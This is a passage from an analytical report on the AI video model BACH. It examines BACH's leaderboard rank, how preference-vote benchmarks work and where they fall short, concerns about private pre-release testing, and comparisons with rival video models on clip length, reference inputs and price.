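The margin grows with the square root of this, so 10 points would become about 14. If the other models' margins grew the same way, BACH would still be behind the first three, but its range of plausible ranks would probably be even wider.

### Sound, reference images and length

Artificial Analysis ranks videos with and without sound on separate lists, and the order can change a lot between them. About a month after BACH's launch, HappyHorse-1.0 led Seedance 2.0 by 84 points on the silent list, enough for 62% of the votes, but the two were tied on the list with sound. Grok Imagine was fourth on the silent list and eleventh with sound. BACH was not among the 23 models on the list with sound, so that list did not rate its voice-over, effects and music.

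The text-to-video lists also exclude picture inputs, which are the main way BACH keeps a character the same. Artificial Analysis has lists for models that start from a picture, but those models use it as the first frame of the video. In Montage, a portrait of a woman is only a guide to her looks, and she might first appear several shots into the film, from the side and in different light. A high score for animating a first frame would therefore be only indirect evidence about Montage.

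The exact length of the videos in May is uncertain, but they were probably five to ten seconds long, much shorter than a 30-second film with six cuts. Artificial Analysis now uses 10-second videos, or a model's maximum length if it can't reach 10. Its *Video Model Comparisons* measured speed and price on five-second videos at 720p, which may have been an older standard setting, but those measurements don't establish what voters watched. In launch week, MindStudio listed six seconds as the length of an ordinary BACH request.

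Voters may not have seen BACH's native 1080p output either. In October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* announced that 1080p videos were coming to the silent image-to-video list, which implies that the list used a lower resolution until then. The silent text-to-video list may have had the same limit. Resolution was not decisive, since a 720p version of Seedance finished ahead of both 1080p versions of Kling.

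The test measured how good single clips look, which matters to BACH's customers because each shot in a film has to look good. Thousands of votes are much better evidence of that than a reel of examples chosen by the company. A model that lost badly on single clips would be unlikely to make an attractive advertisement out of seven of them. But sixth place can't show whether BACH keeps a character looking the same from one shot to the next.

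### Who voted

About a month after the launch, Artificial Analysis said its rankings came from "blind user votes" in its Video Arena, a website where anyone can compare videos. Its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* still used similar wording in August. By October, the company's image-to-video scores for videos without audio included public votes only if people had cast them before 1 January 2026. All other votes came from evaluators the company had screened.

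BACH's preview came out in April, so under that rule none of its votes could have come from the public. Perhaps screened evaluators were already voting in May and the website still had the older wording. Or perhaps the public did vote on BACH and Artificial Analysis later discarded those votes. This matters because a visitor who clicks through a few videos for fun may judge them less carefully than a trained evaluator.

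Arena (2026) runs its own blind ranking of text-to-video models, with different voters. On 12 May it had ByteDance first with 1,457 points and Alibaba second with 1,435, the reverse of their order on Artificial Analysis's silent list. Kuaishou held third and fourth place on that list, but neither it nor Video Rebirth had a model in Arena's top twelve. The two rankings may also differ in their prompts, models and use of sound, so the different results shouldn't be attributed to taste alone.

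Arena's size also casts doubt on Video Rebirth's claim that the Artificial Analysis test is "the largest blind benchmark for AI video". Arena had collected 420,893 votes on text-to-video models by 12 May. Its first twelve models averaged about 30,000 votes each, while the six in PixVerse's table averaged about 6,300.

### How the test has changed since May

The current version of the silent ranking uses 500 prompts. Artificial Analysis tags each one with a use, such as advertising or live-action film, and an ability, such as physics or camera control. It samples evenly across combinations of the two, so a model can't reach the top by doing well on a single popular type of request.

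One of the abilities, "Multi-Scene & Narrative", includes transitions between shots and keeping a person's identity across them, which is close to what Video Rebirth advertises. Camera control is also relevant because its examples include the whip pan and the rack focus, which the company used to promote BACH. Artificial Analysis can publish a separate ranking for each ability once it has enough votes, and those two would be worth checking before the overall list for a customer considering BACH.

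Even the multi-scene category is a much easier test than a Montage film. A ten-second clip of the café advertisement would end partway through the third shot, before the woman returns. The model also works from text alone, so its video can pass if it generates a woman who stays consistent, even if she doesn't look like the actress the agency has hired. The category has a modest effect on a model's overall place. Two of the ten abilities concern sound, so if the silent test leaves those out, multi-shot stories make up about an eighth of the comparisons.

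Artificial Analysis has tightened the voting as well:

- Only votes from screened evaluators count, and they can vote only after each video has played for at least eight seconds.
- About one comparison in five is a check with an answer on which people strongly agree. If an evaluator fails these checks, the company removes every vote from that session.
- Short hints tell evaluators which aspects of the video the prompt is meant to test.
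- The intervals now include the uncertainty in the other models' scores, and a simulation of the whole list produces the range of plausible ranks.

The scores are now on a new scale, with Kling 3.0 fixed at 1,000. Kling 3.0 had 1,250 points in May, so subtracting 250 converts BACH's 1,227 to 977. Comparing the original 1,227 directly with scores on the new scale would greatly overrate BACH. The converted score doesn't predict how BACH would do today, because the prompts are different and votes on earlier sets of prompts no longer count.

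### What a preference vote can miss

A pairwise vote always picks a winner, so some model will rank first even if all the videos are bad. A test with fixed criteria can fail every model. The Markup's *How We Tested AI Generated Dance Videos* (2026) asked leading video models for particular dances and checked whether the dancers performed them. None of the videos showed the requested dance, and in some, heads turned separately from their bodies or limbs melted and formed again.

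People also disagree about which video is better. In a blind study for *WorldJen*, the benchmark in *An End-to-End Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Generative Video Models*, seven people compared videos from six models and cast 2,696 votes. Two people agreed 66.9% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for random choices. Based on the votes, the six models fell into three tiers. A small gap in this kind of ranking therefore often means that viewers disagreed, and an agency whose clients have unusual tastes could reasonably prefer the model in ninth place.

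Forced choices hide ties too. Ameli and colleagues point out that ties make up a notable part of human comparisons and that ordinary Elo ratings don't account for them. BACH's expected 49% against Kling 3.0 Omni could mean that most people found the videos about equally good and picked almost at random, or that people had strong preferences but split about evenly, which would be a very different situation for a customer.

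People often worry that quick comparisons reward showy work. In a few seconds, a voter will easily notice bright colours and a sweeping camera but may overlook a detail such as a missing coffee stain. The worry is reasonable for BACH's intended use, since Huang and colleagues found almost no correlation between visual beauty and overall skill at following a script. Artificial Analysis's hints should help by directing attention to the prompt's requirements, but the vote still isn't a measurement because the evaluator chooses a favourite.

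NVIDIA, which offers software for running such votes, recommends them for subjective questions, such as which of two videos looks more plausible, and automatic measures for questions with a correct answer. Much of what Montage is supposed to do can be checked against a correct answer, such as whether the film has seven shots and whether the third cut comes at 12 seconds. Voting is better suited to judging the acting and lighting.

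### Testing in private before release

The best-known criticism of rankings by vote concerns chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, then the leading ranking of that kind, using data on two million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that an undisclosed policy let a few companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

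Choosing the best of many scores helps a company even if all its versions are equally good. Suppose it submits ten identical versions, each with a true score of 1,217 and BACH's margin of error of 10 points. By chance, the best of the ten will score about 8 points too high on average. With 27 versions, the advantage is about 10 points, which would be enough to move a model from sixth place to fourth in the May table. The advantage should shrink if the published model then collects new votes, but a company can announce its rank on the first day.

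The operators of Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena, rejected the study's conclusions. They wrote in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company could submit as many versions as LMArena had capacity for, and that large laboratories submitted more because they developed more. They also defended the scores of two identical models the researchers had submitted, 1,069 and 1,054, because the intervals overlapped. According to The Decoder, they also argued that private testing is good if it helps companies make models people like.

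The point about the intervals is correct, since a gap of 15 points is well within the noise when one of the margins is 27. But the main objection still stands, because a company that picks its best score is taking advantage of that noise. Equal access doesn't remove the problem either if one company can afford to prepare 27 versions and another only one. The argument about pleasing users is stronger. A company that tests several real improvements and releases the one people prefer has made a better product, at least for the kind of request in the test.

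There is no evidence that Video Rebirth tested many versions of BACH, which would have been harder for it than for Meta because it has about 30 employees and limited money for computing. But the preview that people voted on may have differed from the model that customers got on 7 May. This happened with Meta's Maverick model, which reached second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025 with a version "optimized for conversationality". People who tried the public model were puzzled that it seemed worse. A video company could make a similar change for an ordinary reason, such as cutting costs by releasing a faster version with fewer denoising steps.

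Chatbot Arena's operators, now called Arena, have since adopted rules for this. Under the 30 April 2026 version, a company must confirm in writing that its pre-release model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena marks the score as preliminary until then. If the model isn't public within two weeks of the score's release, or turns out to be different, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

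Artificial Analysis accepts no payment for listing a model or for a good result, and it labels services that run an altered version of a model. It also tests some models before they are public, as it did with BACH, but its published method has no requirement like Arena's that the tested and public versions match. Video Rebirth could resolve this uncertainty for BACH by confirming that the preview and launch versions were the same, or by having Artificial Analysis test the public version under that version's own name.

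## BACH beside rival video models

When BACH launched in May 2026, it could make a longer film from one request than most of its competitors, but several caught up within about three months. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reports that by November, standard clips ran 15 to 30 seconds and built-in sound had become a basic expectation.

The table compares BACH with its rivals at launch and in late 2026. The launch prices come from Artificial Analysis in about June, and the later ones mostly from October. The feature details for BACH and MAGI-2 come from their developers, Video Rebirth and Sand.ai. Most of the other feature details come from resellers and outside tests, so they are less certain. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

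The places in the last column come from different rankings. Those for the launch models come from the May ranking of silent text-to-video, and those for the later models come from an October ranking of models that animate a picture and add sound. MAGI-2 came out in November and entered a newer image-to-video ranking.

| Model | Longest video | Several shots | Reference inputs | Sound | Resolution | Price per minute | Place |
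| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At launch | | | | | | | |
| BACH 1.0 | 30 s | Yes | Pictures of people and places | Yes | 1080p | – | 6th |
| Kling 3.0 Omni (Kuaishou) | 15 s | Yes | Starting picture or more | Yes | 1080p | $16.80 | 4th |
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | 15 s | Yes | Starting picture or more | Yes | 720p in the test | No API yet | 2nd |
| HappyHorse-1.0 (Alibaba) | – | – | Starting picture or more | Yes | – | Not yet announced | 1st |
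| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 8 s | – | Starting picture or more | Yes | Up to 4K | $24.00 | Outside the top six |
| Late 2026 | | | | | | | |
| BACH | 30 or 45 s | Yes | Pictures of people and places | Yes | 1080p | – | – |
| MAGI-2 (Sand.ai) | 30 s | Yes | 10 images, 5 videos, 5 audio clips | Yes | 1080p, upscaled | About $4.30 | Joint 1st |
| Kling 4.0 (Kuaishou) | 30 s | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | 30 s | Yes | 30 images, 10 videos, 10 audio files | Yes | – | $34.12 | 3rd |
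| MiniMax H3 | At least 15 s | Yes | Starting picture or more | Yes | 768p in the test, 2K available | $4.80 | 1st |
| FLUX 3 Max (Black Forest Labs) | – | – | Starting picture or more | Yes | 720p in the test | $2.55 | 2nd |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 (Google) | – | – | Starting picture or more | Yes | – | $9.12 | 4th |
| Wan 3.0 (Alibaba) | 30 s | – | Images, video, audio, documents | Yes | 1080p | $12.00 | 5th |

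### Thirty seconds or forty-five

BACH's limit of 30 seconds per generation was about twice that of its closest well-known competitors. In May, the software vendor PonPon wrote in *BACH 1.0* that most rivals stopped at 8 to 15 seconds. Veo 3.1 made clips of 4 to 8 seconds, according to invideo's price list, *AI Video Generation Credits & Usage*. Kling 3.0 Omni could make 15-second clips.

ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 in July, and Lu and colleagues report that it generates 30 seconds of video in one pass. Alibaba followed in August with Wan 3.0, which also generates up to 30 seconds at once, according to Atlas Cloud, which sells access to video models. Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 reportedly makes clips of 3 to 30 seconds.

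BACH may have since moved further ahead. The Forbes article that Karmi translated seven weeks after the launch gives BACH's limit as 45 seconds, not 30. Translators rarely get numbers wrong, so Forbes probably printed 45 too. If Video Rebirth hadn't raised the limit by then, someone at the company may have given Forbes a figure for a version still in development.

With a 30-second limit, BACH matches four of the late-2026 rivals in the table. With a 45-second limit, it would still make longer films in one request than any of them is known to make. Many television advertisements run for exactly 30 seconds, so an agency might rarely need the extra time, but a workshop making short dramas could fit a longer conversation into one request.

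A higher limit would also be a small clue to how Montage works. Going from 30 to 45 seconds takes 2.25 times as much attention computation if BACH applies full attention across the whole film, but only 1.5 times as much if it joins short segments. A company could raise the limit within seven weeks either way, but segments would make it easier.

### The claim to be first

Video Rebirth called BACH "the first AI video engine to deliver true character consistency", along with accurate realism and cinematic fidelity. The company also called it the first system built to carry out a director's intentions for identity, emotion, camera work and story in a single workflow.

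These claims are hard to test. If a rival keeps its characters consistent, the company can still say that the consistency isn't "true". The second claim depends partly on what the developers meant to build. But readers can check when rivals introduced the individual features.

Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 could already generate several shots from one request. It came out in February 2026 with multi-shot storyboarding, according to AI in Arabia's *Video Rebirth Raises 80 Million for AI Video Engine*. Huang and colleagues later found that Kling 3.0 made the right number of shots in 95% of its videos, so the feature worked well at a basic level.

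Sound was common by then too. Of the 23 models on Artificial Analysis's June list of text-to-video models with sound, 22 came out before BACH's public launch. The oldest, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, dates from September 2025.

High resolution was not new either. Kling 3.0 had a 1080p version, and AI in Arabia credits it with 4K video at 60 frames a second. Artificial Analysis listed no Kling version above 1080p, so the 4K figure may refer to a separate mode or an upscaled file. *Concat-ID* and other published systems already used reference portraits in 2025.

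The length of BACH's videos was more unusual, especially combined with its other features. The research model HoloCine was trained on longer multi-shot sequences in 2025, but at a much lower resolution. In late November 2026, Faisal wrote in *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* that rivals had "only recently begun to offer" 30 seconds of 1080p video with dialogue, effects, ambience and music in one pass. Video Rebirth had advertised something close to this combination more than six months earlier.

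There are two differences. Video Rebirth says Montage works in one step for the user, though the system could still make several passes internally. Its launch announcement lists voice-over, effects and music but doesn't mention characters speaking on screen, which most short dramas need, though a product advertisement can do without it.

BACH was probably among the first commercial services to turn reference pictures and a shot list into a 30-second film with sound. The evidence doesn't show that it was the first with consistent characters or directed emotion, because no published test compares BACH on either with the models available in May.

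### What the newer models accept

Several of the late-2026 models also take more kinds of reference material than Video Rebirth has described for BACH. According to DomoAI (2026), a video platform that offers Seedance 2.5, the model accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio files, as well as chosen first and last frames. MAGI-2 accepts up to 20 items in one request.

Video references could help with the problem of the famous actress, because a short clip of her crying shows how her face moves. An audio file could likewise capture her voice. BACH's launch announcement mentions only pictures as references, so BACH may have to invent her facial movements and voice, although Video Rebirth could have added other inputs since May.

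Wan 3.0 also accepts documents, including PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, so an agency could upload a client's brief or a storyboard without first turning it into a prompt. Support for these file types doesn't guarantee that the model will follow a long brief accurately.

MAGI-2 is the closest match to what BACH originally offered. The Chinese video start-up Sand.ai announced it on 24 November in *MAGI-2* (2026). The model makes up to 30 seconds of 1080p video at 25 frames a second, with sound, and lets the user control the timeline. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) that it can also read scripts of up to 20,000 characters and place cuts to the millisecond.

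The claim about milliseconds probably means that users can enter times in milliseconds. At 25 frames a second, a new picture appears only every 40 milliseconds, so a cut in the finished video can't be more precise than that. An agency could still use this to time each of the café advertisement's six cuts, which Montage may not allow.

MAGI-2 can also change selected details in a video it has already made. If the label on the steel cup has a misspelled word, the user may be able to correct it without paying to regenerate the whole film. QbitAI also reports that MAGI-2 can plan the shots, camera moves and action from a short story outline, which would suit a customer who has an idea but no shot list.

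BACH may still have an advantage in picture detail. Sand.ai says MAGI-2 is designed to upscale video to 1080p, while Video Rebirth says BACH generates 1080p directly. Going by Qiu's comparison, the difference would matter mainly for fine texture.

MiniMax H3 has open weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers, and Sand.ai plans to release MAGI-2's weights. Running a model this way gives a studio with an unreleased character an alternative to Video Rebirth's protected production environments, because the studio can keep its pictures on its own computers.

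Running a model as large as MAGI-2 in-house would be expensive. Only about 28 billion of its 480 billion parameters are active for any one token, which reduces the computation, but the computer still has to hold all of them in memory. At two bytes each, they take up 960 gigabytes, which would fill twelve 80-gigabyte chips, and the video itself needs additional memory. Many studios would probably rent the model instead.

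### BACH's missing price

Forbes reported in June that BACH had the lowest cost per minute among the top ten models, but Karmi's translation gives no amount. The launch announcement doesn't include a price either, and the ranking that PixVerse copied in May listed BACH's API price as "coming soon".

Other companies' prices give a rough upper limit. Three of the five models ahead of BACH in May had an API price in Artificial Analysis's June table:

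- Kling 3.0 at 1080p cost $20.16 a minute.
- Kling 3.0 Omni at 1080p cost $16.80.
- Grok Imagine cost $4.20.

If Forbes compared BACH with these prices, BACH must have cost less than $4.20 a minute. This limit is approximate because the table covers video with sound, and some companies may charge less for silent video. HappyHorse-1.0 and Seedance 2.0 had no API price at the time, so "cheapest of the top ten" may have meant cheapest of the models with an API price.

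Subscription prices can't settle the matter. At MindStudio's launch-week figure of 1.5 cents per credit, if BACH uses k credits for each second of video, a minute costs:

60 × k × $0.015 = $0.90 × k

To cost less than $4.20 a minute, BACH would have to use fewer than about 4.7 credits a second. At that rate, a 30-second film would take about 140 credits, and a month's 800 credits would cover five complete films. But BACH's actual credit rate is unconfirmed, and a company may charge businesses a different price through its API.

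Customers often have trouble comparing prices because video models are billed in different units. invideo's *AI Video Model Pricing (Aug 2026)* (2026) found five in use, including credits, tokens, seconds and whole videos. Converted to a common unit, ten seconds of 1080p video with sound cost between $0.40 and $8.40. The company warned that resellers often charge two or three times the official rate.

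BACH's price advantage may not have lasted. In October, Artificial Analysis listed FLUX 3 Max at $2.55 a minute and MiniMax H3 at $4.80. It listed Kling 3.0 and Kling 3.0 Omni at exactly half their June prices, which suggests a price cut or a change in the settings. Veo 3.1 still cost $24.00.

Some of the lower prices are for lower-resolution video. The FLUX 3 Max entry is for 720p and the MiniMax H3 entry is for 768p. At 2K, invideo's figure for MiniMax H3 works out at $7.80 a minute. A rival's 1080p price, where there is one, is a fairer comparison with BACH's.

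MAGI-2 is a more direct comparison. According to QbitAI, a 30-second video at 1080p costs 15 yuan, or about $4.30 a minute at seven yuan to the dollar. QbitAI puts this at a tenth of the price of leading closed models. It is about an eighth of the October price for Seedance 2.5, but more than a third of the price for Wan 3.0.

For one advertisement, these differences hardly matter. A 30-second film costs $2.40 with MiniMax H3 and about $17 with Seedance 2.5, and an agency would spend far more on the people who write and check it. They matter much more for the short-drama workshops on Video Rebirth's list of trial customers. Suppose a workshop makes an 80-minute series and generates every scene five times. It pays for 400 minutes of video:

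400 × $4.80 = $1,920 with MiniMax H3

400 × $34.12 = $13,648 with Seedance 2.5

The cheaper model is a good choice only if it doesn't need many more attempts. At these prices, a customer could generate each scene about seven times with MiniMax H3 for the cost of one attempt with Seedance 2.5. The lowest price can also come with poor results. In June, Agnes-Video-V2.0 cost $0.30 a minute and ranked last among the 23 models with sound.

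### Rankings from June to December

New models quickly changed the top of the rankings after BACH's launch. In October, six models were close enough to share the lead on Artificial Analysis's image-to-video ranking with sound. MiniMax H3 was nominally first, followed by FLUX 3 Max, Seedance 2.5, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 and Wan 3.0. These five had all come out since July.

Seedance 2.0 placed highest among BACH's launch rivals, in seventh. HappyHorse-1.0 was 12th, Veo 3.1 was 13th and Kling 3.0 Omni was 17th. Based on their scores, Kling 3.0 Omni would win about 31% of votes against MiniMax H3.

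BACH was almost level with Kling 3.0 Omni in the silent text-to-video ranking in May. BACH has probably lost ground to newer models too, unless Video Rebirth has improved it since. The October ranking can't show how much, because it covers a different task and includes sound.

Open models have also become much more competitive. MiniMax H3 ranked first among open models in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, a November list of text-to-video models with sound. Pika H3 Flex was second and cost only $2.10 a minute. According to gen-ai.news, at least one open model was among the top three overall.

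Sand.ai's video model improved substantially in three months. MAGI-2 averaged 1,150.3 across four Artificial Analysis rankings, compared with 998.5 for the preview version released in August. On a single ranking, a gap of that size would mean MAGI-2 winning about 71% of votes against the preview. The average combines rankings with and without sound, so this is only a rough guide.

MAGI-2 also weakens BACH's claim to stand out among start-up models. According to Karmi's article, BACH was the highest-placed model from a start-up when it entered the silent ranking. MAGI-2, from the start-up Sand.ai, tied for first place among image-to-video models within a day of its launch. That result was on a different task, so it doesn't show that MAGI-2 would beat BACH at making a film from a shot list.

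In Arena's separate ranking, an even newer Google model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, has taken the lead.

As of early December 2026, BACH's place on the current silent text-to-video list is unclear. Artificial Analysis has introduced version 2.1 of the test since BACH's debut, and its methodology gives several reasons why a model might leave the list:

- Version 2.1 counts only votes between models on its own roster, and Artificial Analysis says that a few models left as a result.
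- The tests cover services with an API that is public or soon will be. Private installations for individual clients don't qualify.
- A model needs a minimum number of votes before it appears.

Video Rebirth advertised API access for studios, agencies and business partners. This could mean a public service open to any developer, or private arrangements with selected clients, which would not qualify BACH for Artificial Analysis's default list. Artificial Analysis can also hide a modified version of a model from that list, such as one distilled to run faster. If BACH is missing, the reason could be its form of access or a change in the test, so its absence would be poor evidence that people had stopped liking its videos.
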